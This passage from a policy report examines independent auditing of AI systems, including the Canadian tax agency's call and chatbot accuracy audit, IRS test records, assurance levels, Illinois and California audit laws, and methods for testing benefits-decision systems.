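The tax agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% since 2019. The auditors' much lower rate of 17% covers only general questions, which make up about 20% of the calls that agents answer. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) therefore overstated the finding when it reported that fewer than one in five callers about personal income taxes got an accurate answer. If general questions make up the same share of calls about individual taxes, overall accuracy would be about 84% using the recorded calls, or 78% using the auditors' 17% for general questions.

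The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap between 17% and 50%. All the auditors' questions were about tax, while real callers also ask easier general questions, such as how to contact another office. The 50% is also imprecise, because only about ten of the 51 recordings would have contained a general question. An auditor that writes its own questions can find weaknesses that ordinary calls rarely expose, but it can't treat the score as the error rate for all callers.

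The auditors asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, two on each of three subjects. It answered two correctly, while other public AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers would run from 10% to 70% for Charlie and from 44% to 97% for a tool with five right answers.

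The result also went out of date quickly. Charlie was a rule-based chatbot, and the agency moved it to generative AI that November, according to *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The agency reported about 90% accuracy for the new version in tests before release, but the Auditor General's test did not cover that version.

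Calls alone couldn't have explained why agents gave wrong answers, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada also had access to internal records. It found that accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, compared with 45% for call length and keeping to the schedule. It also found that the agency hadn't corrected wrong information given to a caller, even after its own evaluators noticed the mistake. The agency agreed to give accuracy more weight, but this may not lead to improvement, since the Auditor General had already found problems with answers to general questions in 2017.

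### Missing test records at the IRS

In 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US tax agency (IRS), examined the records for five of the agency's AI uses. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that one had documents describing how staff had tested it and the other four had none.

Without the missing records, an outsider can't repeat the tests or judge how good they were. Their absence doesn't prove that the systems were untested or inaccurate, since IRS staff said that they had checked the quality of the data, and the inspector general accepted that they had done checks. The responsible unit admitted that better records would probably improve its decisions about risk, but it hadn't made them a priority.

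The IRS agreed to the recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the White House budget office's deadline for documenting its minimum practices. An inspector could check the new records by picking one reported test and having IRS staff rerun it.

### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates.

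| Level | Time and cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Selective reporting of good results; careless practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
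| AAL-3 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Small hidden training runs; selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but said that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Some of its many authors work for organisations that test AI or certify products, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in more auditing. The table is still useful because it shows clearly what each level misses.

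The levels mainly concern safety and security at AI developers, but a benefits inspectorate could adapt them. If a laboratory only submits claims and trusts the agency's account of the system, its audit is roughly at AAL-1. If it also inspects the logs and confirms which version is live, the audit is closer to AAL-2. Neither level guarantees a precise error rate, because even an auditor with full access needs enough test claims to estimate it.

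### Laws, pledges and a proposal

Illinois went furthest in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which became law in July and requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act that appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

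Under that text, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for its work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair, but the Gujarat experiment suggests a weakness in the law. An auditor paid a fixed fee may still want next year's contract, and the engrossed text provides for neither random assignment of auditors nor back-checks. The audit also concerns compliance with the act, which deals with catastrophic risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, so it wouldn't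 measure how often a benefits system wrongly refuses claimants.

California's scheme is voluntary for companies. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

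The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. An earlier version would have created a state commission to set both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act leaves out the commission. The governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reports. A registry helps buyers find a tester but leaves the choice to them.

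At the federal level, independent testing rests only on promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor for each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Earlier that month Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The value of these promises depends on who picks the testers and whether they can publish bad results without the company's permission.

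*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. It proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the work through industry fees. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient auditor. But the fee scheme is opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or a large customer required them to join. The clearinghouse would also need back-checks, because assigning auditors doesn't ensure that they do the work.

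### Tests for correlated errors

Testing a random sample of claims can miss a fault that affects only a small group of them. Suppose one of the benefits agency's ten forms accounts for 1% of claims, and the system gets 22% of those claims wrong. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include about ten on that form, and the system would get about two of them wrong.

A laboratory can do better by writing 100 claims and entering each one on all ten forms. This gives it 1,000 tests but requires only 100 reference judgements, because each claim's facts and right answer are the same on every form. If the system gets 97 right on each of nine forms and 78 on the tenth, the difficulty of the claims can't explain the difference. The laboratory can vary the language or the age of the wage data in the same way. It shouldn't report the combined result as the live error rate, because the test would show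 4.9% errors, while the rate across the real mix of forms would be about 3.2%.

New versions need testing before release, so the contract must require the provider to give them to the laboratory in time. An urgent repair could be released first if the laboratory tests it within days. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

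The laboratory then has to confirm that the agency installed the tested version. It can keep a copy of that version in a secure environment, draw 75 live claims from the case log after release, and run them on the copy. If the live version's decision differs from the copy's on 4% of claims, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 75 decisions won't match. This check works only if the system always produces the same decision for the same claim.

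A common test set can reveal faults that several operators share, but confidentiality clauses can hide them. If 20 agencies each hire a laboratory that may report only to its client, nobody can see that the same claims failed everywhere. The contracts therefore have to let the inspectorate receive the result for each claim.

If one laboratory tests all 20 agencies with an answer key based on a mistaken reading of the rules, it will approve the same wrong decisions at every agency. To guard against this, a second laboratory could independently write a fifth of the test claims and their answers.

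### Objections to independent testing

Testing costs money that an operator could spend on improving its system. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate of $300,000, a yearly audit would cost the benefits agency 25 cents for each of its 1.2 million claims, but a town that decides 10,000 claims would pay $30 per claim. Their estimate is for frontier AI, and a simpler test of a benefits system should cost less. Towns that use the same product could also share one test of it, and each town could then audit a small random sample of its own decisions.

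Companies worry that testers will leak trade secrets or security details. Established ways to reduce that risk include working on company premises, using monitored devices and having separate teams that each see only part of the material. The Illinois bill allows developers to restrict note-taking and the removal of documents. A complete ban on notes would be a mistake, because a later auditor couldn't check the work, but the notes can stay on site. Software may eventually help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, have tried a method that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small AI systems that weren't in commercial use.

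The shortage of qualified testers is harder to solve. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, with more capacity than the reformed plants needed. If only three laboratories were qualified to test AI systems, random assignment would keep sending the same testers to the same companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation and teams drawn from several organisations. Lowering the entry standard would produce more testers sooner, but some would miss serious faults. The shortage should matter less for ordinary decisions than for frontier models, because experienced caseworkers can write and judge benefit claims without knowing how to train a model.

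Finally, an audit can turn into a checklist that an operator passes by producing the right documents. Gujarat's usual system required auditors to recertify every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors still misreported 29% of readings. An overseer can make a checklist harder to pass by requiring tests on cases the operator hasn't seen, and by sending a second tester, unannounced, to repeat some of them.
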